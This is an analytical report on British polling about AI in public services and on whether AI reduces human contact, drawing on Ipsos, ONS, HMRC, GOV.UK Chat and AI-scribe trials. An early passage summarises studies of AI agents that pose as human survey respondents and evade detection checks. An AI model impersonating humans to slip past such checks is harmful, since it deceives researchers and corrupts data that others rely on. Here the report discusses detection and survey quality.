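The answers also put a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who clicked at random. Judging by Deloitte's labels, the main question had seven possible answers, so a seventh of random clicks should have fallen on "AI won't have much impact either way". Only 2% of respondents chose it. Even if all of them clicked at random, random clickers could have made up at most about a sixth of the sample, and the true share must be lower because some people will have meant that answer.

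AI agents are harder to rule out because they can give sensible answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of the checks it faced over 6,000 trials. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

Survey researchers Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that this overstated the danger, because passing the checks in one questionnaire is much easier than going undetected in a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's identity, device and behaviour across surveys. One of them works for Prolific, a company that runs such a panel, and another used to advise it. Prolific also paid for a study that found signs of AI in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in 16% of those from a thirteenth,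 Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood told the website Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that outsiders could not verify this because Prolific had not let them use its detection tool.

The most useful evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried their tests for AI agents on people they had met in person, 2.4% of whom failed at least one of the five best tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, with most of the others between 9% and 20%. Some of the failures will have been humans who pasted in text or looked up answers. The samples were small, at 76 to 205 people per platform, and Ipsos's panel was not one of the seven.

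One agent in that study escaped detection every time. Its designer knew all the tests in advance, and it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1, so using it would lose money. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) is less reassuring. Existing detection methods did little better than guessing when an AI agent completed a whole survey in the role of a particular person. A new method that compares a respondent's answers with one another raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

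Many specialists think careless humans are still a larger problem than bots, including several quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Pollsters discard many responses before publishing. The polling firm Focaldata reported that more than 12,000 people entered three of its recent studies, but only 40% remained in the final data after it removed dropouts and suspect cases.

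In a statement on data quality, Ipsos says it checks the identity of iSay members, uses that panel for most of its surveys and currently bars 200 outside suppliers. According to Ipsos' *Online Data Quality Matters*, its software looks for people who answer too fast, click the same response every time or closely resemble another respondent. It also looks for AI-written answers, "especially on open-ended questions". Looking for AI-written answers would have helped little with the AI questions in December, which respondents answered by ticking boxes. The best single test in the study by Zhang and colleagues would also have helped little, because it measured how people type.

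Ipsos has not given a failure rate for this poll. If some AI agents got through, they may have made AI look more popular than it is. Zhang and colleagues asked all their respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, and those who had failed the tests approved considerably more than those who had passed.

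## Do other surveys agree, and is opinion changing?

Other surveys mostly support the Ipsos poll's main result, that more people in Britain expect harm from AI than expect good. Opinion of AI has worsened since 2024, and much of the change came after the summer of 2025. But few pollsters have asked specifically about public services, and their results depend heavily on how they worded the question.

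### The best check

The Office for National Statistics surveyed 3,510 people aged 16 and over in England, Scotland and Wales from 3 to 28 June 2026 (ONS, 2026). In the survey, 38% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 13% thought it had more benefits than risks and 43% thought the two were equal. That is a net score of −25, compared with −14 in the Ipsos poll.

ONS chose people at random from those who had completed one of its earlier surveys, and 40% replied. Nobody could volunteer and there was no upper age limit, so the survey avoids two weaknesses of the Ipsos poll. It has a smaller weakness, which is that everyone invited had already been willing to complete an official survey, and such people may trust the state a little more than others do.

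The two surveys found almost the same share of people who saw mainly risk, but this is partly coincidence, because the questions were about different things. ONS asked about AI in general, after showing respondents a definition with six examples, including voice assistants, ChatGPT, facial recognition and self-driving vehicles. Only one of the six, medical diagnostic tools, had much to do with public services. The hopeful shares differed more, at 23% for Ipsos and 13% for ONS. People may be slightly more hopeful about AI in public services than about AI in general, or opinion may have worsened in the six months between the surveys.

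The ONS also asked which tasks, if any, people would trust AI to do. Customer service was the most commonly chosen task, at 27%. Only 5% chose caregiving and 4% chose decision-making in government, and 32% would not trust AI with any task.

This fits the worry about human judgement in the Ipsos poll, but people are probably less hostile to AI in government than the 4% suggests. "Decision-making in government" could mean setting taxes or approving a benefit claim, and the question was about AI doing the task itself, not helping an official. Ten months earlier, about half of people had told the ONS they would trust at least one public service to make some use of AI.

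### Other surveys of AI in general

The largest survey comes from the technology department (DSIT), which the Burnham government decided to disband. DSIT (2026) wrote to 83,694 randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026 and obtained usable answers from 30,698 people, some on paper. About one in five adults at those addresses took part. DSIT asked respondents to score AI's overall effect on society from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). Most (58%) chose a score between 4 and 7. Few gave extreme scores, but more people chose the lowest score (8%) than the highest (2%).

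Verian ran a much smaller poll at almost the same time as Ipsos. According to its *Polling Methodological Note* (2026), the company questioned 1,427 adults from 12 to 15 December 2025, using a panel that it recruits from a controlled sample of addresses. Seventy-two per cent were concerned about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions, and 68% about companies using it to replace workers. Verian also measured how strongly people felt, which Ipsos did not. Forty per cent were "very concerned" about the replacement of human judgement and 38% about the replacement of workers. Only 18% were confident that people were using AI responsibly, while 47% were not.

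The table compares the main results on AI in general. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which supports faster adoption of AI, commissioned its poll from Ipsos. The last row comes from Ipsos Global Trends, a long-running international survey. Ipsos (2026) previewed the survey's British results on 11 September.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute for Global Change | 30 May to 4 June 2025 | 3,727 UK adults, Ipsos Knowledge Panel | Is AI a risk or an opportunity for the UK economy? | 39% risk, 20% opportunity |
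| Verian | 12 to 15 December 2025 | 1,427 adults in Great Britain, random-sample panel | Concern about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions | 72% concerned, 7% not |
| DSIT | November 2025 to March 2026 | 30,698 UK adults, random addresses | AI's effect on society, from 1 to 10 | 8% scored 1, 2% scored 10 |
| ONS | 3 to 28 June 2026 | 3,510 adults in Great Britain, random sample of earlier respondents | More risks or more benefits? | 38% risks, 13% benefits |
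| Ipsos | Published September 2026 | British adults | AI is having a positive impact on the world | 35% agreed, 49% disagreed |

These surveys cover different subjects and use different scales, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. But pessimists outnumbered optimists in all of them, including those that used random samples. The Ipsos result is therefore unlikely to be due to its use of a volunteer panel.

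The other surveys are less helpful on whether people fear reduced human contact most. DSIT's respondents most often worried that AI would give inaccurate information (74%), followed by privacy and security (69%), the spread of false information (64%) and job losses (63%). In the ONS survey, 81% said AI could make it hard to tell whether news was fake, and 77% worried about the use of their personal data without consent. Ipsos's list of fourteen risks did not include misinformation. Reduced human contact came top of that list, which was written for public services, but it might have ranked lower on a list of concerns about AI in general. Concerns about jobs and privacy rank high on both kinds of list.

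### Why the age gap almost disappeared

The ONS found no difference between age groups in the share of people who saw more risks than benefits, but in the Ipsos poll the net score fell from −3 among under-35s to −26 among over-55s.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the share of people in the Ipsos poll who saw mainly risk rose by only six points with age. ONS could easily have missed a gap that small. If its sample had 500 people under 30 and 1,000 over 70, for example, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about ±5 points before weighting. When ONS asked people about themselves, it did find, as Ipsos had, that hope fell steeply with age. Forty-seven per cent of those aged 16 to 29 agreed that AI would benefit them, against 16% of those aged 70 and over.

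Age seems to matter more when pollsters ask about personal effects than when they ask about society. In the Tony Blair Institute's poll, 16% of people aged 16 to 24 saw AI mainly as a risk, rising to 41% of those aged 65 to 74. The institute's summary suggests that this question was about people's own lives. Ipsos Global Trends used a much broader statement, "I fear that technological progress is destroying our lives", and people of all ages were equally likely to agree.

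A small 2024 telephone survey shows the same split among people who hardly use the internet. The polling company Savanta conducted it for the government alongside a large online survey, and DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports the results. Of this group, 51% expected AI to have a negative effect on them personally and 17% a positive one. They were more hopeful about society as a whole, with 43% expecting a positive effect and 34% a negative one, almost the same as in the online survey. Only 77 people answered these questions, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference between the two answers is large.

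A retired person may think AI has nothing to offer them, yet be no more pessimistic about its effect on the country than a 25-year-old. Public services involve both personal and national concerns, since people need the NHS themselves and also have opinions on how it should work. This may be why the age gap in the Ipsos poll was moderate.

Young people also worry about their jobs. Nearly half of under-50s told ONS that AI could put their job at risk, compared with 4% of people aged 70 and over. This fear affects answers to a question about AI in general far more than answers to one about improving the delivery of public services.

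Polls may understate worry among older people because some are unfamiliar with AI tools. In Verian's poll, 23% of people aged 65 and over had never heard of ChatGPT or any of its rivals, so Verian did not ask them how concerned they were. Among the older people it did ask, 92% were concerned about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions, compared with 77% of those aged 18 to 24. As a share of everyone aged 65 and over, the figure is 70%, which makes older people appear less concerned than the younger group.

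The random surveys also cover the over-75s, whom Ipsos left out. When DSIT asked about AI's benefits to society, people aged 75 to 84 most often chose better diagnosis and treatment of illness (39%), while those aged 85 and over most often answered "don't know" (37%). In the ONS survey, people aged 70 and over were the least willing to trust AI with customer service but the most willing to trust it with medical diagnoses and treatment decisions (29%, against 13% of under-30s). The very old may therefore be less hostile to AI in the NHS than the trend in the Ipsos poll suggests, at least when it is used for diagnosis.

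Women were warier than men in the ONS survey too, with 42% of women and 34% of men seeing more risks than benefits. Women were no more likely than men to name any particular harm, but men were more likely to expect AI to raise their income, improve their job prospects or make them safer. As with age, part of the gap seems to come from differences in what people expect to gain.

### What people think of AI in public services

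There is less evidence about public services themselves. Opinium's survey for Nesta is the closest match to the Ipsos poll in time and subject. Horton reports that 41% of UK adults thought AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. That wording combines two opinions, so someone who thinks AI is dangerous but wants hospitals to use it carefully has no good answer. Even so, the statement is much stronger than "more of a risk than an opportunity", and about as many people agreed with it.

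Opinion was more favourable in the summer of 2024, when Savanta surveyed 4,947 adults online for the government's tracker. Forty per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the quality of public services, compared with 43% for society as a whole and 52% for healthcare.

Two other polls covered both AI in general and AI in government. The Tony Blair Institute reports that opinion on AI in public services leaned towards risk, much as opinion on AI in the economy did, but it gives no percentages for public services. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, for which YouGov collected the data in December 2025, found a wider difference between views of AI in general and views of its use in public services. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents were concerned about AI and 19% were excited, yet more people were positive than negative about its effects on healthcare and on the efficiency of government services.

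The Ipsos result is therefore weak evidence that the public objects to AI in the public sector in particular. People seem to judge it about as harshly as AI in general, or slightly less harshly, and they view medical uses more favourably.

### A happier result from a company that sells AI

ICS.AI, a British company that sells AI to public bodies, announced in March 2026 that the public strongly supported using AI to improve public services. It had surveyed 2,000 UK residents in January, a few weeks after the Ipsos poll. Intelligent CISO's *Britons back AI to enhance accessibility and speed in public services* reports that 47% of respondents believed AI would improve services for residents and 60% that it would make them more accessible.

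| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | 15 July to 16 August 2024 | 4,947 UK adults, online | AI's effect on the quality of public services | 40% positive |
| Horton, on the Opinium survey | Published 11 December 2025 | More than 2,000 UK adults | AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector | 41% agreed |
| The Ipsos poll | 12 to 18 December 2025 | 5,847 UK adults aged 16 to 75, online quota sample | More of an opportunity or a risk for improving delivery? | 37% risk, 23% opportunity |
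| Intelligent CISO, on the ICS.AI survey | January 2026 | 2,000 UK residents | Will AI improve services for residents? | 47% yes |

The ICS.AI and Ipsos results can both be accurate, because ICS.AI's figure covers only the chance of improvement, while Ipsos asked people to weigh opportunity against risk. Someone who expects AI to improve services but thinks the danger to jobs or privacy is greater would answer ICS.AI positively and Ipsos negatively. The 15% who chose better quality from Ipsos's list of benefits is also not comparable with ICS.AI's figure, because respondents were choosing from thirteen answers.

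Another of ICS.AI's questions was less fair. In response to it, 45% said they would prefer AI-driven services with faster outcomes "rather than waiting for traditional, human-led services". This wording presents the AI service as fast and the human one as slow, so respondents could not choose a quick answer from a person. It also doesn't mention anything people might lose by giving up the human. Even with this wording, the AI option fell short of a majority, though the figure had risen to 48% by June, according to Compare the Cloud's *ICS.AI survey* (2026).

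The sample may also have included too many keen AI users. In the June survey, 40% of respondents said they regularly used AI at work. DSIT's much larger random survey implies that only about 32% of adults had used generative AI for work at all in the previous three months (59% had used it, and 54% of those had used it for work). The two surveys were a few months apart, and ICS.AI may have counted only people with jobs, so the comparison suggests possible bias but doesn't prove it.

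ICS.AI's commercial interest shows most clearly in how it explains the results. In *The State of AI in Britain 2026* (2026), 49% of respondents said the government was not moving fast enough to prepare the country for large-scale technological change. Martin Neale, the chief executive, took this to mean that people were asking "why we are not further ahead" with AI. But preparing for change could equally mean retraining workers or passing stricter laws. Half of the same respondents wanted AI investment to prioritise making the technology trustworthy and well regulated, and two-thirds wanted AI tools restricted for under-16s. The company published these answers alongside a proposed "UK Sovereign AI Charter", which includes changes it wants the government to make to help British AI firms.

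ICS.AI's survey needs more checking than Deloitte's because it supports what its sponsor already wanted to say. Its most useful finding is that many people who worry about AI also expect it to improve some services.

### Britain compared with other countries

Britons are unusually wary of AI. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), which gives the British results of a 32-country survey, 62% said products and services using AI made them nervous and 29% said they were excited by them. Across all the countries, people were almost evenly split.

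| Statement about AI | Great Britain | 32-country average |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services using it make me nervous | 62% | 50% |
| Products and services using it excite me | 29% | 51% |
| It has profoundly changed my daily life in the past 3 to 5 years | 35% | 54% |
| I trust it not to discriminate or show bias | 38% | 55% |
| I trust companies that use it to protect my personal data | 37% | 47% |
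| Products and services should have to disclose that they use it | 85% | 80% |

Britons are further from the average in their excitement about AI (22 points lower) than in their nervousness (12 points higher). Ipsos groups Britain with other anxious English-speaking countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia. Ipsos Global Trends, which asked whether AI was having a positive impact on the world, found Britain to be the third least positive country.

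British workers were less likely than average to expect AI to replace them in the next five years (22%, against 35%), so fear for their own jobs does not explain the difference. Most Britons did, however, expect AI to make the national job market worse.

International comparisons like this exaggerate some differences. Online samples in poorer countries tend to include a larger share of city-dwellers and graduates than the population does, and these people are often keener on new technology. People in some countries are also more likely than the British to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. That could help to explain Britain's low score on excitement, but not its high score on nervousness. The survey also covered commercial products as well as services, and people who like AI in their phones might still object to it in their hospitals.

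### Is opinion changing?

The Ipsos poll alone cannot show a trend, because Deloitte published answers to the three AI questions only for December 2025. If Ipsos asked the same questions for an earlier edition, Deloitte did not compare the results. The closest earlier poll is the one Ipsos ran for the Tony Blair Institute in June 2025. Without a percentage for public services, it shows only that opinion was leaning towards risk six months earlier.

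Opinion of AI in general is easier to follow. In summer 2024 the government's tracker found that 43% of people expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 33% a negative one. In the month the tracker's fieldwork began, ITIF, an American think tank that favours new technology, reported a similar balance in *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), based on a survey of more than 2,000 adults. Two-thirds of those adults, though, already expected AI to increase unemployment.

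The best evidence of change comes from organisations that have asked the same question more than once.

| Survey and answer | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS: AI has more risks than benefits | 25% (August 2024) | 38% (June 2026) | +13 |
| ONS: disagree that AI will benefit me | 20% (August 2025) | 27% (June 2026) | +7 |
| Ipsos: AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 46% (2023) | 38% (2026) | −8 |
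| Ipsos: AI products excite me | 37% (2025) | 29% (2026) | −8 |
| Ipsos: AI is having a positive impact on the world | 42% (2025) | 35% (2026) | −7 |
| Ipsos: technological progress is destroying our lives | 55% (2025) | 62% (2026) | +7 |

All six moved in the same direction. In 1997, Ipsos first asked people whether technological progress is destroying lives. The share who agreed in 2026 is the highest on record and double that of 2013. The wording is melodramatic, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the level of agreement is less informative than its rise.

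The ONS figures suggest that the change has sped up. The share who did not expect to benefit from AI rose six points in 21 months, from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025, then another seven points in the ten months to June 2026. ONS changed its definition of AI slightly over this period, adding self-driving vehicles and a statement that AI can work independently. That may have made AI sound a little more alarming in June 2026 than in August 2024, but it can't explain the seven-point rise, because the definition was the same in August 2025 and June 2026.

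Few of AI's supporters seem to have changed their minds. The share who expected to benefit only slipped from 38% in November 2023 to 36% in June 2026, while the share with no view either way fell from 47% to 37%, so on balance undecided people have become sceptical. A similar shift occurred on the question about risks and benefits, where the share answering "don't know" fell from 10% to 5% after August 2024.

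Later polls show no sign that opinion of AI is recovering. In September 2026, after a week of public warnings about the technology, YouGov published an article titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI firms. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling companies were still far more unpopular.

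The reason opinion has worsened is less clear. Ipsos suggests that people may think AI is failing to live up to the hype. The warnings that preceded YouGov's September poll suggest the opposite worry, that AI is becoming too powerful. The surveys don't separate these explanations, and both could be true of different people. A purely British cause, such as the change of prime minister, probably doesn't fully explain the shift, because Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI had also worsened after improving for two years. The American shift was sharpest among young adults.

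Greater use of AI has not reversed the trend. The Tony Blair Institute found that 56% of workers who had never used generative AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it every week at work. It recommended helping more people to use AI, but acknowledged that people might use AI because they already like it. It also thought that attitudes might improve naturally as today's young people grew older.

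AI use has become more common since then. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two-thirds of adults use AI, and YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in October that half of Britons used it every week. But King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% deliberately limit their use, largely because of privacy and security concerns. If familiarity were enough to make people comfortable with AI, opinion should have improved over the past year.

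The Ipsos poll took place in the middle of this decline. If it were repeated now, more than 37% would probably see AI as mainly a risk to public services. But this is a guess based on opinion of AI in general, and people could have become more worried about chatbots and AI companies without changing their minds about hospitals using AI to read scans.

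## Does AI reduce human contact in public services?

Reduced human contact was the risk people chose most often in the Ipsos poll. AI can either reduce contact or increase it, depending on how it is used. A chatbot that explains childcare support replaces a conversation with someone on a helpline, while an AI scribe that writes up a medical appointment saves the doctor work and may leave more time for the patient.

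In Britain, AI has so far mostly replaced human contact in short, routine enquiries. Overloaded phone lines have probably done more than AI to stop people reaching a human. AI scribes reduce doctors' paperwork, and some patients get more of the doctor's attention, but researchers who timed appointments did not find that the appointments got longer.

### The chatbot on GOV.UK

GOV.UK Chat answers typed questions about tax, benefits, driving and other government business. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built it on Anthropic's Claude models and restricted it to the site's official guidance. GDS opened it without publicity to users of the GOV.UK phone app on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May.

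The government's announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promoted Chat as an alternative to a long wait on the phone. It cited research suggesting that Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions, which would leave staff more time for complex cases. Helplines would stay open for people who needed them. Ministers were therefore promising less human contact for simple questions and more for hard ones.

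Chat was too small at its launch to have done much of either. More than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions by 14 May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). That is about 300 questions a day, while HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, takes around 100,000 calls a day. Even if every question had replaced a call to HMRC, calls would have fallen by only 0.3%. The GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users that week, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), so little more than 1% of them had tried Chat.

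Use of GOV.UK Chat has grown since, but the Government Digital Service (GDS) has been vague about how much. In July, its *GOV.UK app one year of easier faster services in your pocket* (2026) put the number of users at "thousands of people". In August, its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool experimental.

Before the launch, the Government Digital Service (GDS) tested Chat in two pilots. The first gave a web version to 10,136 people, who asked 23,838 questions. The second put Chat in the app for 641 people, who asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 90% of answers were accurate, up from 76% in the earliest test, and that Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Assessors applied a strict standard, failing any answer that fell short of GOV.UK's published guidance, and many of the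 failed answers were incomplete rather than wrong. An incomplete answer can still do harm if it leaves out a condition that disqualifies someone from a benefit.

GDS also found that 73% of app users thought Chat was useful and 64% were satisfied with it. These figures apparently come from 45 survey responses, since they match 33 and 29 people out of 45. Even for a random sample, the margin of error on the 73% figure would be about ±13 percentage points.

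Some people in the pilots said Chat had saved them a phone call. Others wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records, which Chat could not arrange. GDS is working on letting Chat transfer people to a department's staff in the same window, which could make it a quicker way to reach a human. For now, people with questions that depend on their own case still have to contact the department separately.

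The pilots can't show how many conversations Chat replaced. GDS used timed tasks, diaries, surveys and reviews of the answers, but it did not compare how often users and non-users rang a helpline. Some users would never have rung anyone. The company Policy in Practice estimates that about £24 billion of benefits and other support goes unclaimed each year. Some people don't claim because they don't know they qualify. If Chat tells one of them about Pension Credit, it hasn't replaced any human contact, and making a claim may lead to the person speaking to someone.

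### Driving licences

A chatbot at the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) answered 498,780 people without human help in 2025–26, according to a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency* (2026). The agency handled 964,576 webchats that year, so the chatbot seems to have dealt with about half of them.

Before the DVLA introduced its chatbot, everyone who opened a webchat joined a queue for a human adviser, according to the agency's official record of the tool. The chatbot has therefore replaced some human contact, at least on webchat, but it handled under 6% of the DVLA's 8.9 million contacts. It also answers people at night, when no advisers are available.

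The DVLA's phone lines take around 900,000 calls a month. An AI voice system has replaced another automated system, the old keypad menus, and halved the time callers spend on that step, according to Horton (2026) in *In the Spotlight*. Callers who need a person may therefore reach one sooner.

### Tax and benefit phone lines

HMRC has spent years moving people from the phone to its website and app. Most of the technology involved little AI, but the shift is the best British evidence of what happens to human contact when a public service encourages people to use self-service.

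HMRC hoped that online services would handle simple questions and free its advisers for people who needed help. The National Audit Office's *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service*, from May 2024, found that these services had eased pressure on the phone lines less than HMRC expected. Callers spent a combined 798 years on hold in 2022–23, more than twice as long as in 2019–20.

The trade article *Taxpayers let down by Poor HMRC customer service* reports from the same audit that advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than three years earlier, but that the average call lengthened from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds. The total time advisers spent handling calls therefore fell by only 6%, so the drop in the number of calls greatly exaggerates the loss of human contact. Longer calls would be expected if easy questions had moved online and hard ones had stayed on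 the phone, although inexperienced staff or more complicated tax affairs could also explain them.

In the first 11 months of 2023–24, HMRC's phone system could not cope with the number of calls and cut off 43,690 callers who had already waited 70 minutes, the BBC's *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service* reported. HMRC also restricted calls deliberately. It ended some after playing a recorded message about its online services, and stopped or restricted the calls it would take on four helplines, according to a letter from Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee. The letter is quoted in *PAC report criticises HMRC's customer service deterioration*, published by CIOT, the tax advisers' professional body.

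The committee and Jim Harra, who then ran HMRC, disagreed more about HMRC's motives than about what had happened to callers. The committee concluded in January 2025 that HMRC had "sought to degrade its telephone service" to push taxpayers online. Harra called this "completely baseless" and said that waits had fallen by 17 minutes since the previous April, Civil Service World reported.

The phone service has since improved. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives these figures:

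| Measure | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to reach an adviser that succeeded | 71.5% | 85.1% |
| Average wait on the phone | 18 min 38 sec | 12 min 35 sec |
| Interactions through digital or automated channels | 76.2% | 78.0% |

Human contact became easier to get while more people were using digital services, so the two can happen together. HMRC credits the improvement partly to better online services and guidance and partly to extra funding for more advisers, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The digital share rose by less than two percentage points, so online services are unlikely to account for most of the improvement.

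HMRC still aims to answer only 85% of attempts to reach an adviser, because having enough staff for the busiest days would leave some idle on quiet ones. It met that target in 2025–26, when about one attempt in seven went unanswered. It missed its other five headline targets, including the one for customer satisfaction, according to *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26*, a review of the results by the accountancy body ICAEW.

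HMRC wants at least 90% of interactions to be digital or automated by 2029–30. If the total number of interactions stayed the same, phone advisers and staff who answer letters would handle less than half as many as they do now, because their share would fall from 22% to 10%. HMRC estimates that online services or guidance could have resolved about two-thirds of the calls its advisers took. Some of those callers may have tried the website first and got stuck, or wanted a person to confirm that they had understood it.

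HMRC will use more AI in the next stage. In May 2026 it announced a new AI-enabled contact centre, to be introduced in phases from 2026–27. The system is meant to direct people to the right adviser or to automated help. Its effect on human contact will depend a great deal on how easily callers can refuse the automated help, and HMRC's record with recorded messages gives some reason to doubt that this will be easy.

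Benefit phone lines have also changed in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Carers who call about Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone with a disability, still speak to a human, but one who works for the outsourcing company G4S. In UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), an MP asked how the government checks the advice G4S staff give, and the minister replied that the Department for Work and Pensions approves their training and specialists monitor the calls.

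### People who cannot use online services

Replacing human contact with AI is hardest on people who can't use the AI. GOV.UK Chat works only in the GOV.UK app, which needs a phone running at least iOS 16 or Android 10. Computer Weekly noted that this includes some fairly old models, such as the iPhone 8 and Android phones from 2019, but people without a smartphone can't use the app at all. When a reader raised this on the GDS blog, GDS replied that the website was available on any device with a browser and that it planned to explore a web version of Chat.

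The age of people's phones is one barrier to using Chat. Another is that it works only in English. In the Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*, charity workers said it would best suit people who read well and already trust the system. Lizzie Cho, who runs Nova New Opportunities, a North Kensington charity that supports people affected by the Grenfell Tower fire, had noticed people becoming more afraid that their personal data would count against them when they claimed benefits. Chat tries to block personal details, but someone has to persuade people of that. Nova's staff do this kind of work face to face, for example by sitting down with people who are wary of the NHS app and explaining it.

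Josephine McCartney of The Childhood Trust said some people may find it easier to ask a chatbot about benefits, because claiming them carries a stigma. She also said that speaking to a person can relieve the loneliness of a single parent who is short of money.

Many people who have internet at home still struggle with particular websites, so the number affected depends on the service. Goundar (2025), in *HMRC castigated by MPs for cutting customers off calls*, put the number who cannot use HMRC's online services at seven million. HMRC's specialist teams gave extra support to around 210,000 people in 2025–26, and charities it funds helped about 44,000. This help reaches few of the seven million, though many of them won't need to contact HMRC in a given year, and others will ring the ordinary helpline or ask a relative. HMRC will more than double its funding for the charities from April 2027.

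Online services could in theory help these people too, by taking everyone else out of the phone queue, but only if the service keeps enough advisers once the queue gets shorter. ICAS's *HMRC publishes 2026 Annual Charter Report* records a similar point from a body that represents HMRC users. In its 2026 assessment, that body asked HMRC to balance its digital ambitions with adviser support and other ways to get in touch.

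### What people thought of earlier digital services

The Ipsos poll's question on digital technology covered nine parts of public services, and five of them bear on contact.

| Effect of digital technology on | Positive | No difference | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information you receive | 29% | 41% | 20% | +9 |
| How you are treated | 23% | 44% | 24% | −1 |
| How personalised the service is | 22% | 38% | 30% | −8 |
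| How well services deal with complaints | 19% | 36% | 28% | −9 |
| How many times you have to repeat yourself | 20% | 36% | 32% | −12 |

People were happiest with digital services for getting information, which is what GOV.UK Chat provides. They were unhappiest when a service had to identify them or respond to something that had gone wrong. Opinion was evenly split on how services treated them, and the largest group had noticed no difference. Most people therefore don't remember earlier digitisation as dehumanising, though few think it made services more personal.

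These answers are about websites, apps and booking systems, so they are only a rough guide to AI. A good AI system might save people from repeating themselves by giving each new official a summary of their case, but a chatbot without access to their records would be one more place where they have to explain it.

An earlier Ipsos survey for Deloitte asked what people would improve about contacting public services. It took place in October and November 2023, and Deloitte published it in the 2024 edition. Offline contact, by phone, post or in person, was a priority for 34%, and online contact for 31%. Slightly more (35%) wanted contact at different times of day or at weekends, something a chatbot does well. The most common request, at 39%, was not having to repeat their details, and 29% wanted a consistent point of contact, such as the same person each time.

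The public seems to want more of both kinds of contact. The 34% is probably too low, because Ipsos ran this survey online too.

### What happens to the minutes AI saves

AI can also save staff time, but whether the public gets any of that time depends on how managers use it. In an imaginary clinic, ten doctors each see 24 patients a day in 20-minute slots, talking for 15 minutes and writing notes for 5. If the clinic buys an AI scribe that cuts note-writing to 4 minutes, each doctor gains 24 minutes a day.

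| Use of the saved time | Doctors | Patients a day | Conversation per patient | Total conversation a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scribe | 10 | 240 | 15 min | 60 hours |
| Longer conversations | 10 | 240 | 16 min | 64 hours |
| More appointments | 10 | 250 | 15 min | 62.5 hours |
| Fewer staff | 9.5 | 240 | 15 min | 60 hours |

If the clinic keeps its 20-minute slots, the doctor can talk to each patient for a minute longer. If it shortens them to 19 minutes, each doctor can fit in a 25th patient, and the clinic can see ten more people a day. Or it can treat the same 240 patients with nine and a half doctors instead of ten, which will appeal to managers who have a staffing target.

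The scribe works equally well however the saved time is used, but the effect on human contact differs. Longer appointments give more contact to patients who already had one booked, while extra appointments give contact to people on the waiting list. If the saving goes to the budget, neither group gains contact. Doctors could also use the 24 minutes to finish work on time, which wouldn't increase contact that day but might keep them in the job.

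Supporters of AI, such as Deloitte's Rachel Charlton, usually describe the first outcome. Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft in the UK and Ireland, went further in *How AI is putting the humanity back into UK public services* (2026), writing that AI was enabling public servants "to be more human". He described social workers in South Wales and Lancashire who had more time for families, and doctors who were relieved to type less. Microsoft sells the software, including a medical scribe called Dragon Copilot.

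Hardman also cited government trials suggesting that AI could save civil servants nearly two working weeks a year. That is about 20 minutes a day, close to the saving in the imaginary clinic. He wrote that this time "could be spent" on better services, but the other outcomes in the table are also possible.

### Trials of AI scribes

The largest NHS trial of an AI scribe supports the optimists. Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children led tests of the scribe, Tortus, at nine NHS sites, with over 17,000 patient interactions. Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits* reported that NHS England sponsored the work. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Implementing AI-Scribing into outpatient clinics to enhance care and reduce burnout* reports that clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, although appointments were 8.2% shorter.

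An appointment can be shorter and still include more direct interaction if the clinician had been typing for much of it. Suppose a 20-minute appointment used to include 12 minutes of direct interaction. With those changes, it would last 18.4 minutes and include 14.8 minutes of interaction.

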